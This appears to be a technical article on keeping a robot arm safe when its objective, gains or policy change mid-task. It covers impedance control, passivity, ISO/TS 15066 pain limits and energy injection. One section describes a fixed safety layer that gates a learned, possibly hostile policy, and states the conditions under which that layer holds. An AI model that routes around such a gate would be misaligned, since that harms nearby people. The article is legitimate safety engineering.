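# Keeping Safety Guarantees Intact While a Robot Changes Its Objective Mid-Task

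## Which parts of a robot's task can change, and what must stay bounded

Physical human-robot interaction is the branch of robotics that deals with contact between people and machines, whether accidental or deliberate. A caged factory arm can repeat one program for years, but an arm that works beside a person may have to change its goal, stiffness or whole plan mid-movement because the person pushes it, a learned controller adapts or a new instruction arrives. Its engineers have to keep speed, contact force and energy within bounds before, during and after the change.

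Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, describe a robot arm that carries a coffee mug from the top of a cabinet down to a table while a person sits nearby. If the arm carries the mug too high for the person's taste, the person can take hold of the arm halfway along and push it lower. Under most controllers, the arm gives way but returns to its planned path once the person lets go, so the person has to push again. Losey and colleagues instead treat the push as a correction, so the arm revises its plan and finishes the trip lower down. This suits the person better, but it also means that software rewrites the plan of a moving arm while somebody's hand is on it.

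### What can change while the arm moves

A robot's *objective* is what it is trying to achieve at a given moment. It can be given as a target position, a set of reward weights or an instruction. The simplest change is a new target, as when someone slides a coaster 20 centimetres to the left and the robot arm has to set a mug down there instead.

New reward weights change more of the robot's behavior. In Losey and colleagues' formulation, the arm scores each possible path on a few features, such as the mug's tilt and its distance from the table, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The planner picks the path with the highest total. A larger weight on staying close to the table changes the entire remaining path, not just the part the person corrected. After a correction over one table, the arm will also stay low over a second one.

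The controller's *gains*, the constants that set how hard the arm pulls towards its path and how strongly it resists motion, can also change while the objective stays the same. Turning a valve or opening a door requires this, since friction and load differ between objects. *Variable impedance control and learning* (Abu-Dakka and Saveriano, 2020) reviews many rules for varying the gains, some of which have opposite effects. One, from Muratore and colleagues, raises a joint's stiffness with the square of its distance from the planned path, which improves tracking. On the mug arm, it would stiffen the joints against the hand correcting them. Lee and Ott's rule softens the arm as a person pushes it off its path, which makes correcting it easier, and stiffens it again only beyond a set bound.

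Finally, someone may replace the whole policy, the function that turns sensor readings into actions, or give it a new instruction. Many recent robots run on a *vision-language-action (VLA) model*, a large neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot actions, and these models often handle a change of task poorly. *DeRail* (2026) reports simulations with five instruction-following models in which the instruction changed after the arm had started another task. One of them, π0.5, completed the new task in 90.0 percent of trials when the switch came at step 10, but in only 34.4 percent when it came at step 25. On a second benchmark, with switches between steps 21 and 27, none of the five completed the new task in more than 0.8 percent of trials. The experiments discarded the old task's remaining commands at the switch, so stale commands do not explain the result.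 The models tended to continue whatever movement the camera image suggested. Even after extra training on the instruction "remain still", a model that received it mid-movement often failed to stop, and it tended to continue the grasp when the gripper was close to an object.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Causeway*, found the same weakness in three VLA models. Success rates after a switch ranged from 3 to 26 percent, and rose to 47 to 65 percent when they wrote a correction into the network's internal signals. A person at the table therefore cannot rely on telling such a model to stop, and something other than the model has to be able to halt the arm.

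### Impedance and admittance control

The person feels only the arm's motion and force, whatever changes in the software. Neville Hogan's *Impedance Control* (1985) argued that controlling position or force alone is inadequate, because handling an object couples the arm to it mechanically. *Energy in Robotics* (Folkertsma and Stramigioli, 2017) points out that no controller can apply a chosen force to empty air or reach a chosen position behind a rigid wall. A controller can, however, always regulate the relation between force and position.

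*Impedance control* does this by making a robot respond to displacement as if a spring and damper tied it to its target. For one direction of motion, the arm then obeys

$$M(\ddot{x}-\ddot{x}_r)+B(\dot{x}-\dot{x}_r)+K(x-x_r)=F$$

Here $x$ is the arm's position, $x_r$ is its planned position at that instant, and $F$ is the force of the person's hand. One dot means velocity and two mean acceleration. The stiffness $K$ is how hard the imaginary spring pulls, in newtons, for each metre the arm is off its path. The damping $B$ is a drag that grows with the arm's speed relative to the plan and takes energy out of the movement. The inertia $M$ is how heavy the arm feels when someone tries to speed it up or slow it down. If the person holds the arm steadily 10 centimetres below its path, the first two terms vanish and the hand works only against the spring, which takes 20 newtons at a stiffness of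 200 newtons per metre and 100 newtons at 1,000.

New targets and new reward weights change $x_r$ in this equation, while new gains replace $K$, $B$ or $M$. A new policy can change both $x_r$ and the gains at once. A policy that commands motor torques directly bypasses the equation.

An arm under impedance control measures its displacement and produces a force, so it needs motors whose torque the software can set. Most industrial arms accept only position or velocity commands, so engineers use *admittance control* for them. A sensor measures the contact force, software computes how a chosen virtual mass, spring and damper would move under it, and the arm copies that motion. In *Mass-Adaptive Admittance Control for Robotic Manipulators* (2025), the software calculates the virtual mass's acceleration, integrates it to get a velocity, and sends that to the robot's motion controller.

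Whether impedance or admittance control suits a given robot depends partly on its hardware. Hogan and Buerger (2005), in *Impedance and Interaction Control*, regard impedance as the ideal behaviour for most tasks, since the things a robot touches are mostly masses and rigid surfaces, which respond to a force by moving or staying still. But gearing multiplies the motors' inertia, and it is hard to make a heavy arm behave like a light spring, so admittance control is often more suitable in practice. Losey and colleagues ran their experiments with a simplified impedance controller that had only the spring and damper terms. With this controller, the hand feels the arm's real inertia rather than a value of $M$ chosen by the designer.

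### Passivity as an energy account

A spring can return only the energy that someone has put into it. *Passivity* extends this to a whole machine: a passive system never gives out more energy than it had stored plus what it has received. Califano, Rashad and colleagues (2022), in *On the use of energy tanks for robotic systems*, state the condition for general inputs and outputs. For a hand on an arm it becomes

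$$E(t)-E(0)\le\int_0^t F(s)\,v(s)\,ds$$

where $E$ is the energy stored in the arm's motion and in the virtual spring, and $F\,v$, the hand's force times the arm's velocity, is the power flowing in. The left side is the change in an account balance and the right side is deposits less withdrawals. Any gap between them is energy that damping has turned into heat. Since the balance cannot fall below zero, the person can never get back more than the opening balance plus their own deposits.

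If the target stands still and the virtual spring has a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, a person who pushes the arm 10 centimetres away from the target stores half of 200 × 0.1², or 1 joule, in the spring. When the person lets go, the arm springs back with at most 1 joule of energy.

This holds only while the target and gains stay fixed. Folkertsma and Stramigioli note that a moving target acts as a second input, through which energy enters the spring and then the arm. The mug arm's target moves throughout the trip, even if nobody changes the plan.

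### Stable, passive, harmless

Engineers may call a controller safe based on any of three different guarantees. The weakest is stable motion, which means that an arm touching nothing settles onto its path instead of oscillating more and more widely. Hogan and Buerger show that an arm with this guarantee can still become unstable on contact. They take an arm of mass $m$ and friction $b$ under a common motion controller with an integral term, which keeps adding up the remaining error until the arm has removed it. With nothing in its gripper, the arm is stable as long as the integral gain stays below $bK_P/m$, where $K_P$ is the gain that acts like a stiffness. When the gripper picks up an object of mass $m_e$, the limit falls to $bK_P/(m+m_e)$, so a heavy enough object will destabilise the arm whatever its fixed gains. In their second example, a force-feedback controller is stable in free air,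 but in contact with a spring of stiffness 100 newtons per metre, its oscillations double in size about every third of a second.

A passive arm stays stable against any passive object, however heavy or stiff, because two passive systems can only pass energy back and forth. Folkertsma and Stramigioli also prove that for every non-passive robot, some passive environment would make the energy of the pair grow without limit. They concede that such an environment may never occur in practice, and Califano and colleagues doubt that passivity should be compulsory for every task. Passivity can reduce performance, and some tasks, such as walking, need a steady supply of energy.

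*Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Passivity of Velocity-Sourced Impedance Control* (2019) spells out the usual assumption that the human behaves as a passive element and does not deliberately feed in energy that destabilises the system. But someone who pushes down an arm carrying a mug is supplying energy on purpose. *Interactive Force-Impedance Control* (2025) warns that robots that combine force and impedance control may lose passivity when they interact with active people. Even if the arm remains passive, that only limits the energy it can release to what it has stored or received, and a person who shakes it hard can supply a lot.

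Painless contact requires separate limits on force, pressure, speed and energy, which safety standards derive from measurements of human pain. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, call it a misconception that passivity amounts to safety, since a passive arm that stores a lot of energy can release it very quickly. Conversely, a weak, non-passive arm could chatter against a hand indefinitely without ever reaching a painful force. Pain limits do not cover the coffee, and they do not specify the task. As Zanella and colleagues remark, a robot that stays switched off satisfies them all.

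### A fixed layer beneath a changing one

Re-analysing the whole controller after every change of objective is impractical when its upper part is a neural network that its makers keep updating. The usual solution is a *layered design*, in which a changeable upper layer issues commands and a fixed lower layer keeps them within the *safety envelope*, the set of speeds, forces, energies and positions that the robot may not leave, whatever its objective. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a version in which a learned policy proposes actions at a slow rate, and a faster, independent layer checks each one and can alter or replace it, as a safety filter does. The faster layer needs fresh estimates of the robot's state, corrective actions that the arm can physically carry out, and a fallback for when its own computation fails.

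If the lower layer's guarantee holds regardless of the objective the upper layer pursues, people can push, retrain or re-instruct the robot freely, and the safety case need only cover the lower layer. Otherwise, a new target, new weights, new gains or a new instruction can each require the safety case to be reassessed.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove that independence is possible, on conditions. They consider a gate that decides at each step which actions it would admit, and switches to a certified fallback if the proposal is not among them. The probability that the robot ever breaks its safety requirement is then at most

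$$\sum_t\bar{\alpha}_t+\eta$$

where $\bar{\alpha}_t$ bounds the chance that the admitted set at step $t$ contains even one action that could break the requirement or cut off the fallback, and $\eta$ is the risk left over in the design of the fallback itself. No property of the upper layer appears in the bound, so it survives a replacement of the policy in mid-run, even by a hostile one.

The soundness of the whole set matters because errors accumulate over repeated tests. Suppose a gate tests proposals one at a time and passes a bad one 5 percent of the time. If a planner has only bad proposals, resubmits after every rejection, and the test errors are independent, it has a 40 percent chance of getting one through in ten tries and a 92 percent chance in fifty. The sum over steps also requires a very low error rate. A gate that runs 1,000 times a second makes 60,000 decisions a minute, so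 keeping the first term below one in a thousand for that minute would require an error rate of under two in a hundred million at each step. To address this, Wan and colleagues make the check itself deterministic, which moves all the statistical risk into the estimate of the robot's state, and use error bands for that estimate that hold over the whole run.

Estimates are also limited by the sensors. If the sensors cannot distinguish two situations that call for different decisions, such as a sleeve on the table with and without an arm in it, Wan and colleagues' second theorem implies that a gate that errs in at most 5 percent of cases can be useful in at most 5 percent. Sharing sensors between the layers makes this worse, because a filter that relies on the planner's corrupted camera stream or map can fail together with the planner, as *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out.

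The proof also requires that the upper layer have no other route to the motors and that the gate not rely on new information from the upper layer. The second condition is harder to meet when the robot may touch people. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) defines safety as keeping physical risk within an envelope specific to the task and the user. If a robot carries a mug at head height, the mug could strike a face. If the person then asks for a lower path, the arm could trap a hand against the table. This correction changes which limit applies, and the lower layer has to receive that update from somewhere, quite possibly from the upper layer it is meant to constrain.

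## Setting the limits: from human pain thresholds to robot speed and energy

For industrial robots, the limits on contact with people come from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016. One of the four ways it describes for people and robots to share a workspace is *power and force limiting*, in which a moving robot may touch a person as long as force and pressure stay below set limits for each part of the body. Zanella and colleagues report that ISO carried these limits over unchanged into Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025, its safety standard for industrial robot applications. ISO (2016) suggests that the principles can be useful elsewhere, but it restricts the specification to industrial robots, which would exclude an arm that carries mugs in somebody's home.

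### Where the numbers come from

The pressure limits come from a University of Mainz study funded by DGUV, the German Social Accident Insurance, and summarised in DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*. The researchers tested 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66 at 29 points on the body, in three rounds. DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) describes how a machine pressed a small square plunger with rounded edges against each point and raised the force steadily until the person pushed a button to signal pain.

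Pain thresholds varied widely between people. The median threshold at the chewing muscle was 15 newtons, but the most sensitive tenth felt pain at 9 newtons or less and the least sensitive tenth only at 26 or more. The corresponding limits for the pad of the index finger were 35 and 102 newtons. The presses caused 16 small bruises in 12,047 measurements. DGUV warns that the results do not readily apply to sick people.

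Setting each limit meant picking one number from one of these distributions. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) includes the table of limits that ISO/TS 15066 adopted. According to its notes, each pressure limit is the third quartile of the measured thresholds. Three quarters of the thresholds are therefore at or below the limit, so most people in the study would feel pain before a contact reached it.

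Zanella and colleagues trace both the pressure and force limits to pain measurements, but DGUV's notes attribute the force limits to a review of 180 publications on injury. The notes describe them as thresholds for injuries below level 1, the mildest level of the Abbreviated Injury Scale. The table thus pairs a pain limit for pressure with an injury limit for force. According to Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute that later ran its own tests, nobody had verified the literature-based limits in experiments on people.

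A contact has to satisfy both limits. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, write the permitted force as a function of the contact area $A$:

$$F(A)=\min(\hat{p}A,\ \hat{F})$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the pressure limit and $\hat{F}$ the force limit. For the face these are 110 newtons per square centimetre and 65 newtons, so pressure decides the matter for contact areas up to 0.59 square centimetres and force for anything larger. If the rim of a mug touched a cheek over only 0.2 square centimetres, the permitted force would be 22 newtons.

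Zanella and colleagues suggest that doubling the contact area from one to two square centimetres lets a robot move twice as fast. Under DGUV's interpretation, this is wrong for the face because the force limit already applies at that size. DGUV keeps the force limit for large and padded surfaces because a soft impact can still overload deeper tissue.

### Transient and clamped contact

*Transient contact* is a brief impact from which the body part can recoil. In *clamped contact*, which ISO/TS 15066 treats as quasi-static, the body part is trapped, like a hand between a descending mug and the table. People tolerate short loads better than long ones, so the standard doubles the limits for contacts shorter than half a second. For the back of the hand, *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives limits of 280 newtons during the first half second and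 140 newtons after that. The standard does not double the limits for the skull, forehead and face, so the limit for the face is 65 newtons for both types of contact.

DGUV considers the doubling conservative because the literature behind it reported factors of at least two. Behrens and Pliske's measurements contradict this for much of the body. They squeezed volunteers with the same kind of machine as the Mainz group and struck them with a pendulum, raising its speed in small steps until the person reported pain. For blunt contact, they divided the third quartile of the impact thresholds by that of the squeezing thresholds. The ratio reached 2.8 at a finger joint but was only 1.3 at the abdomen and 1.2 at the breastbone. It was below 2 at 14 of the 25 sites tested outside the head. At the head it was between 1.1 and 1.4, which supports excluding the head from the doubling.

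DGUV wants designers to keep robots away from the head by limiting where the arm can go. Measured limits for the face are a backup for cases where the layout cannot rule out contact.

### From force to speed

In the model below, the force peaks about 9 milliseconds after a bare research arm first strikes a face. A controller running 1,000 times a second has only about nine steps in that time to detect the contact and reverse the arm, so the robot cannot wait for a force reading above the limit before it reacts. The standard therefore converts each force limit into a speed limit that applies before contact.

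Zanella and colleagues derive this speed from a model of two masses joined by a spring. One mass is the robot's *effective mass* $m_R$, which is the mass a person would feel if a given part of the robot struck them in a given direction. The other is the effective mass $m_H$ of the body part, and the spring is soft tissue of stiffness $k$. The robot arrives at speed $v_0$ and the person is at rest. If the person is also moving, $v_0$ is the relative speed, so leaning towards the arm lowers the speed the robot is allowed.

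The tissue compresses until both masses move at a common speed $v_*$. Momentum is conserved, which gives

$$m_R v_0=(m_R+m_H)\,v_*$$

At that instant the two masses together have less kinetic energy than the robot brought in. The difference is

$$\Delta K=\tfrac12 m_R v_0^2-\tfrac12(m_R+m_H)v_*^2=\tfrac12\,\frac{m_R m_H}{m_R+m_H}\,v_0^2$$

The model has no friction, so all of this energy has gone into the tissue. A spring that pushes back with force $F$ holds $F^2/2k$, and at the force limit $F_{\max}$ the tissue therefore holds

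$$U_{\max}=\frac{F_{\max}^2}{2k}$$

Setting $\Delta K$ equal to $U_{\max}$ and solving for the speed gives

$$v_{0,\max}=\sqrt{\frac{m_R+m_H}{m_R m_H}}\;\frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k}}=\sqrt{\frac{m_R+m_H}{m_R m_H}}\;\sqrt{2U_{\max}}$$

The last expression in the paper's formula has $U_{\max}$ where $\sqrt{2U_{\max}}$ belongs. In the face example that follows, this error would give a limit of 0.018 metres per second instead of 0.15. The paper also gives $F_{\max}/\sqrt{k\,\min(m_R,m_H)}$ as an upper bound on the speed when the masses are similar, but the true limit is always higher than that value.

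The same limit can be stated as the kinetic energy that the robot may carry into the collision:

$$K_{0,\max}=\frac{m_R+m_H}{m_H}\,U_{\max}$$

This exceeds $U_{\max}$ because some of the energy stays in the shared motion of robot and body part.

*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) describes how ISO/TS 15066 derives the same speed by assuming a fully inelastic collision, in which the two bodies do not rebound. Real collisions involve some rebound, which has raised doubts about the limit. Zanella and colleagues show that the assumption is unnecessary because the force peaks at maximum compression, before any rebound.

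If a wall or table holds the body part in place, it behaves as if $m_H$ were infinite. The formulas then reduce to

$$v_{0,\max}=\frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k\,m_R}},\qquad K_{0,\max}=U_{\max}$$

and the tissue has to absorb everything the robot brings.

### A face and a Franka arm

Zanella and colleagues apply the model to the Franka Emika Panda, a lightweight arm, without a gripper or load, taking its effective mass as 5.545 kilograms. The standard's values for the face are an effective mass of 4.4 kilograms, a tissue stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre and a force limit of 65 newtons. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) reproduces these three values from the standard's body model, and DGUV's tables list the same force limit and stiffness.

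With $k$ converted to 75,000 newtons per metre, the energy limit for the tissue is

$$U_{\max}=\frac{65^2}{2\times 75{,}000}\approx 0.028\ \text{J}$$

which the tissue reaches when it has compressed by less than a millimetre. If the head can recoil, the speed limit is

$$v_{0,\max}=\sqrt{\frac{5.545+4.4}{5.545\times 4.4}}\times\sqrt{2\times 0.028}\approx 0.15\ \text{m/s}$$

and if something holds the head in place, it is

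$$v_{0,\max}=\frac{65}{\sqrt{75{,}000\times 5.545}}\approx 0.10\ \text{m/s}$$

At 0.15 m/s the arm carries 0.064 joules of kinetic energy. The virtual spring in the previous section, with a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, stored 1 joule when a person pushed the arm 10 centimetres from its target. If all of that energy turned into motion towards a face, the arm would have about 16 times the permitted energy, even though its controller was passive throughout. A push of 2.5 centimetres would store the full permitted amount.

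A heavier robot lowers the speed limit only slightly in free impact. The moving parts of a UR10e, a larger industrial arm, weigh about 30 kilograms, according to *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, which gives an effective mass of 15 kilograms under the standard's formula. The face limit in free impact drops from 0.15 to 0.13 m/s, because the head's inertia largely determines how hard the tissue is squeezed. For a trapped head, the limit drops from 0.10 to 0.06 m/s.

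### How the standard treats a trapped body part

For clamped contact, ISO/TS 15066 removes the doubling of the force limit but keeps the ordinary value of $m_H$ instead of switching to an infinite mass, as if the trapped body part could still move away. Zanella and colleagues say this could underestimate the risk, and a calculation for the Panda supports them. The standard's method allows the robot to move at 0.15 m/s towards a trapped face, but the clamped formula gives an impact force of 98 newtons at that speed, 1.5 times the limit.

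The error is larger for lighter body parts, because recoiling reduces the force on them the most. For the lower arm, the standard assumes an effective mass of 2 kilograms and a clamped limit of 160 newtons. A Panda moving at the speed the standard's method allows would press a trapped lower arm with about 310 newtons.

Other controllers are too cautious. Zanella and colleagues criticise designs that always keep the robot's kinetic energy below $U_{\max}$, including the one in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*. This rule treats every body part as trapped, so it slows the robot down even when nothing could trap anyone. Its advantage is that the controller doesn't need to estimate the person's effective mass or determine whether a wall is near.

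### The robot's effective mass

The value of 5.545 kilograms comes from a rule of thumb in the standard:

$$m_R=\frac{M_{\text{total}}}{2}+m_L$$

where $M_{\text{total}}$ is the mass of the robot's moving parts and $m_L$ the payload. The result is the same in every posture and direction, but the mass that a person feels is not. Pushing the hand of a bent arm sideways may turn only one or two light joints. When an arm is stretched out straight, a push along its length turns no joint at all, and the arm feels extremely heavy. A more exact formula takes this into account:

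$$m_u(q)=\left(u^{\top}J(q)\,M(q)^{-1}J(q)^{\top}u\right)^{-1}$$

Here $q$ is the joint angles and $u$ is the direction of contact. The matrix $M(q)$ is the arm's joint-space inertia, and $J(q)$ converts joint speeds into the velocity of the contact point. The controller needs the direction of a possible contact as an input, and an inaccurate inertia model or an unknown payload causes errors in the result.

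Zanella and colleagues cite experiments by Kirschner and colleagues in which the rule of thumb was often too cautious but missed hazards in some postures. It permits too high a speed whenever the true effective mass is larger than the estimate.

To measure how much the simplifications reduce the robot's allowed speed, Zanella and colleagues placed the Panda's flange, facing down, at points on a 5-centimetre grid and calculated the effective mass in 20 directions at each point. The table shows the average speed limit for each body region when the exact mass is known and the person can recoil. The other columns show what percentage of that speed remains under more cautious assumptions. In the last column, the robot cannot identify which body part it might hit and has to treat every contact as a clamped contact with the face.

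| Body region | Average limit (m/s) | Standard's mass formula | Clamping possible | Both | Both, any contact may be the face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 0.283 | 70% | 85% | 47% | 35% |
| Face | 0.217 | 70% | 85% | 47% | 46% |
| Neck | 1.615 | 84% | 32% | 18% | 6% |
| Back and shoulders | 1.770 | 57% | 49% | 27% | 6% |
| Chest | 1.546 | 57% | 49% | 27% | 6% |
| Abdomen | 1.735 | 57% | 49% | 27% | 6% |
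| Pelvis | 1.795 | 58% | 49% | 27% | 6% |
| Upper arms and elbows | 1.681 | 74% | 40% | 22% | 6% |
| Lower arms and wrists | 1.687 | 78% | 37% | 20% | 6% |
| Hands and fingers | 2.209 | 90% | 26% | 14% | 5% |
| Thighs and knees | 1.536 | 56% | 49% | 27% | 7% |
| Lower legs | 0.828 | 56% | 49% | 27% | 12% |

For most body regions, a robot that knows its posture, recognises the body part and can rule out clamping may move more than ten times as fast as one that knows none of this. Most of the difference comes from having to allow for contact with the face. A robot that might hit a face has to keep to about 0.10 m/s even if it is far more likely to touch an arm, so designers have a strong reason to keep the head out of reach. Clamping reduces the permitted speed relatively little for the face, because the face has no doubled limit for contact without clamping. For the hands, clamping removes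 both the doubled limit and the benefit of recoil.

The hand figures need correcting. With DGUV's force limit of 140 newtons and stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, the formula for clamped contact gives the Panda a limit of 0.22 m/s, but the published figures give 0.31 m/s (14 percent of 2.209). A force limit of about 200 newtons would reproduce the published number. With the standard's 140 newtons, the average limit for free contact with a hand would be roughly 1.5 to 1.6 m/s. By the same check, the chest figures are about a tenth too high and the skull figures slightly too low. The other nine rows agree with DGUV's values. The corrected hand speed is still about 15 times the worst-case speed, so the overall conclusion stands.

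The first column averages over postures and directions, so a robot could not always run at those speeds and would have to slow down wherever its effective mass is above average. A later section covers the difficulties of changing the limit during the movement.

### Pain or injury

Researchers disagree about whether pain is the right thing to limit. Before 2016, many robot designers based their limits on the energy needed to damage tissue, which crash and impact researchers had already measured. In skull fracture tests, this energy had varied less with loading speed than peak force had. With an energy limit, designers also don't have to model the stiffness of the tissue or the shape of the contact.

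Zanella and colleagues still prefer pain as the criterion because, they argue, it sets in before injury, so a limit on pain should prevent both. The injury data come mostly from cadavers, crash dummies and accident reconstructions, which provide little information on mild injuries in living people. Energy also predicts pain poorly, since a needle and a foam ball can deliver the same energy with very different effects.

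The low number of bruises in the Mainz study only partly supports this argument, because each press ended when the person first felt pain, whereas a limit at the third quartile allows most people to be pressed harder than that. Also, the speeds in the face example come from the force limit, which is drawn from the injury literature.

Behrens and Pliske's pain measurements suggest that the standard's force limits are too high for many parts of the body. When they pressed a blunt, padded probe against the chewing muscle, half of the measured pain thresholds were at or below about 22 newtons, a third of the standard's limit for the face. Using the third quartile, as the standard does for pressure, they propose limits of 50 newtons when the face is trapped and 70 when it is struck. The Panda's speed limits would then be about 0.08 and 0.16 m/s, respectively. The change would be larger for other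 parts of the body, such as the shoulder joint, where they propose 70 newtons for clamped contact instead of the standard's 210. The permitted speed would also fall by two thirds.

Behrens and Pliske also dispute the Mainz pressure limits. With the same kind of plunger, the pressure thresholds of a control group of ten people had a third quartile of about 30 newtons per square centimetre at the chewing muscle, while the standard allows 110. The two groups' force thresholds agreed much better, so Behrens and Pliske suspect that the Mainz researchers analysed their pressure data differently. Ten people are too few to settle the matter, but a South Korean study from 2019 had similar results. The limits may change soon, since work on a new ISO document about biomechanical thresholds began in June 2025, according to *Collaborative safety*, an entry in the project list of DIN, the German standards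 institute.

### Contact that lasts

People who guide an arm by hand or carry a load with it may stay in contact for minutes. Zanella and colleagues point out that existing standards do not address the strain, discomfort and overuse injuries that sustained or repeated loading can cause. The clamped limits do not fill this gap, because the Mainz measurements behind the pressure values came from single presses that ended at the first sign of pain. ISO's *Safety of machinery*, a draft on contact with moving machine parts, has separate classes for sustained or trapping contact and for sliding contact, which also shears the skin, but it covers the body only up to the shoulders.

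The speed limit does not control sustained force either, because the two-mass model leaves out the motors. An arm under impedance control keeps pushing towards its target after the impact. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, the arm will press a trapped face with 65 newtons if its target is 6.5 centimetres beyond the point of contact, however slowly the arm was moving when it made contact.

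## How a change of gains or goal adds energy to the arm

Changing the stiffness or target can add many times the 0.064 joules that the Panda arm is allowed to carry into a free collision with a face. This can happen in a single control step, even while the arm is standing still. The motors supply this energy, and passivity at fixed gains and a fixed target does not limit it.

### The energy balance

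Take a controller with only a spring and a damper, acting in one direction on an arm of mass $m$. If $e=x-x_r$ is the arm's displacement from its target, the arm obeys

$$m\ddot{x}=F-Ke-B\dot{e}$$

and the energy stored in its motion and in the virtual spring is

$$S=\tfrac12 m\dot{x}^2+\tfrac12 Ke^2$$

With constant gains and a fixed target, $\dot{e}$ equals $\dot{x}$, and differentiating $S$ gives

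$$\dot{S}=\dot{x}\,(F-Ke-B\dot{x})+Ke\dot{x}=F\dot{x}-B\dot{x}^2$$

The spring terms cancel because the energy the spring loses goes into the arm's motion. Damping can only remove energy, so the stored energy never grows faster than the hand supplies it, which makes the controller passive.

If the stiffness varies and the target moves, two more terms appear:

$$\dot{S}=F\dot{x}-B\dot{e}^2+\tfrac12\dot{K}e^2+f\dot{x}_r,\qquad f=-Ke-B\dot{e}$$

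The term $\tfrac12\dot{K}e^2$ is positive whenever the spring stiffens while the arm is away from its target, and it grows with the square of the displacement. Stiffening the spring while the arm is on target adds no energy, and softening it never adds any. The term $f\dot{x}_r$ is the power the moving target adds by pulling on the arm with force $f$. Changing the damping adds no energy as long as $B$ stays positive, because a damper stores none. *Passive Variable Impedance For Shared Control* (Mühlbauer, Werner and colleagues, 2026) derives the same balance for a full arm pulled by several virtual springs at once.

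### One joule and ten joules

Suppose a person holds the arm 5 centimetres from its target and the software raises the stiffness from 200 to 1,000 newtons per metre. The spring's energy increases by

$$\tfrac12\,(1000-200)\times 0.05^2=1\ \text{J}$$

and the force on the hand jumps from 10 to 50 newtons. Nothing has moved yet, so the motors have done no mechanical work. They deliver the extra joule once the person lets go. It is enough to move an effective mass of 5.5 kilograms at 0.6 m/s, four times the face limit of 0.15 m/s.

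A new goal can add more. If the target of a 500 newton-per-metre spring jumps by 20 centimetres, the spring stores

$$\tfrac12\times 500\times 0.2^2=10\ \text{J}$$

which would accelerate the same arm to 1.9 m/s without damping, almost 13 times the face limit. If the arm was already 5 centimetres off target in the unfavourable direction, the same jump would add 15 joules.

Damping lowers these speeds, but not enough. With critical damping, the smallest amount that prevents overshoot, the arm's speed would still peak at 0.25 m/s after the stiffness change and at 0.70 m/s after the jump in the target.

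Some patterns of repeated gain changes can also destabilise an arm that isn't in contact with anything, as Kronander and Billard (2016) found in simulations in *Stability Considerations for Variable Impedance Control*. For example, if the stiffness is 1,000 newtons per metre whenever the arm moves towards its target and 200 whenever it moves away, and there is no damping, each swing past the target is 2.2 times as large as the one before. The swings grow because the spring stiffens at full stretch, where stiffening adds the most energy, and softens at the target, where softening removes none.

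### Ramps and rate limits

The simplest remedy is to make the change gradually. Abu-Dakka and Saveriano describe controllers that cap learned gains or slow their rate of change before applying them. This requires no plan or force sensor. It works well when the arm can move freely, because the arm returns towards its target while the stiffness is still low, so the later increase in stiffness acts on a small displacement and adds little energy.

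Ramping the stiffness up does not reduce the added energy if the person holds the arm at a constant displacement $e$. The added energy is half the total stiffness change times $e^2$, so raising the stiffness over ten seconds still adds 1 joule.

For a new goal, the speed of the ramp matters more. A critically damped arm whose target suddenly starts moving at a constant speed overshoots that speed by about 14 percent. Moving the target at 0.13 m/s would therefore keep the arm just below 0.15 m/s, though moving 20 centimetres would take 1.5 seconds. But if the arm traps somebody's head on the way, the target keeps moving after the arm has stopped, and at a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre the force passes the face limit after one second.

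Michel, Saveriano and Lee (2023), in *A Passivity-based Approach for Variable Stiffness Control with Dynamical Systems*, attribute this danger to motion plans indexed by time, which receive no feedback on where the arm is. Their controller computes the pull on the arm from the arm's current position, so the pull doesn't build up while something blocks the arm. The original version did not follow the planned speed. Adding a velocity-feedback term corrected this but led to higher contact forces, so they also developed a version that uses optimization beforehand to fit the extra forces needed to follow the planned speed.

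### Limits that depend on damping

Kronander and Billard's conditions tie the permitted rise in stiffness to the damping. For one direction and a constant mass, conditions of this type, which *Adaptive Variable Impedance Control for a Modular Soft Robot Manipulator* (2021) also gives in a form for varying inertia, reduce to

$$B\ge\alpha m,\qquad \dot{K}+\alpha\dot{B}\le 2\alpha K$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. They follow from replacing $S$ with a different energy-like function:

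$$V=\tfrac12 m(\dot{e}+\alpha e)^2+\tfrac12(K+\alpha B-\alpha^2 m)\,e^2$$

For a fixed target and no outside force, its rate of change is

$$\dot{V}=-(B-\alpha m)\,\dot{e}^2-\tfrac12(2\alpha K-\dot{K}-\alpha\dot{B})\,e^2$$

The two conditions make both terms zero or negative, so $V$ cannot grow. Neither condition contains the arm's position or speed, so a designer can check a planned stiffness profile before the robot moves.

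The conditions can permit fast changes. If the 5.5-kilogram arm has a constant damping of 66 newton-seconds per metre, which is critical at a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, $\alpha$ can be as high as 12 per second. The stiffness may then rise from 200 to 1,000 newtons per metre in about 0.07 seconds. Meeting the conditions rules out growing oscillations, but the rise can still add the 1 joule from the first example. If the person let go at the end of the rise, the arm would still reach about 0.39 m/s. With a hand on the arm, the power term in $\dot{V}$ is $F(\dot{e}+\alpha e)$ rather than $F\dot{e}$, so $V$ does not measure the energy that the arm exchanges with the person.

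The conditions can also be too strict for abrupt changes. In *Passivity-Guaranteed Variable Impedance and Compliance Control via Online Parameter Optimization*, Dinc, Daş and colleagues (2026) simulated a stiffness that switched almost instantly between 400 and 600 newtons per metre. With critical damping throughout, the profile violated the stability condition for virtual masses above 1.5 kilograms.

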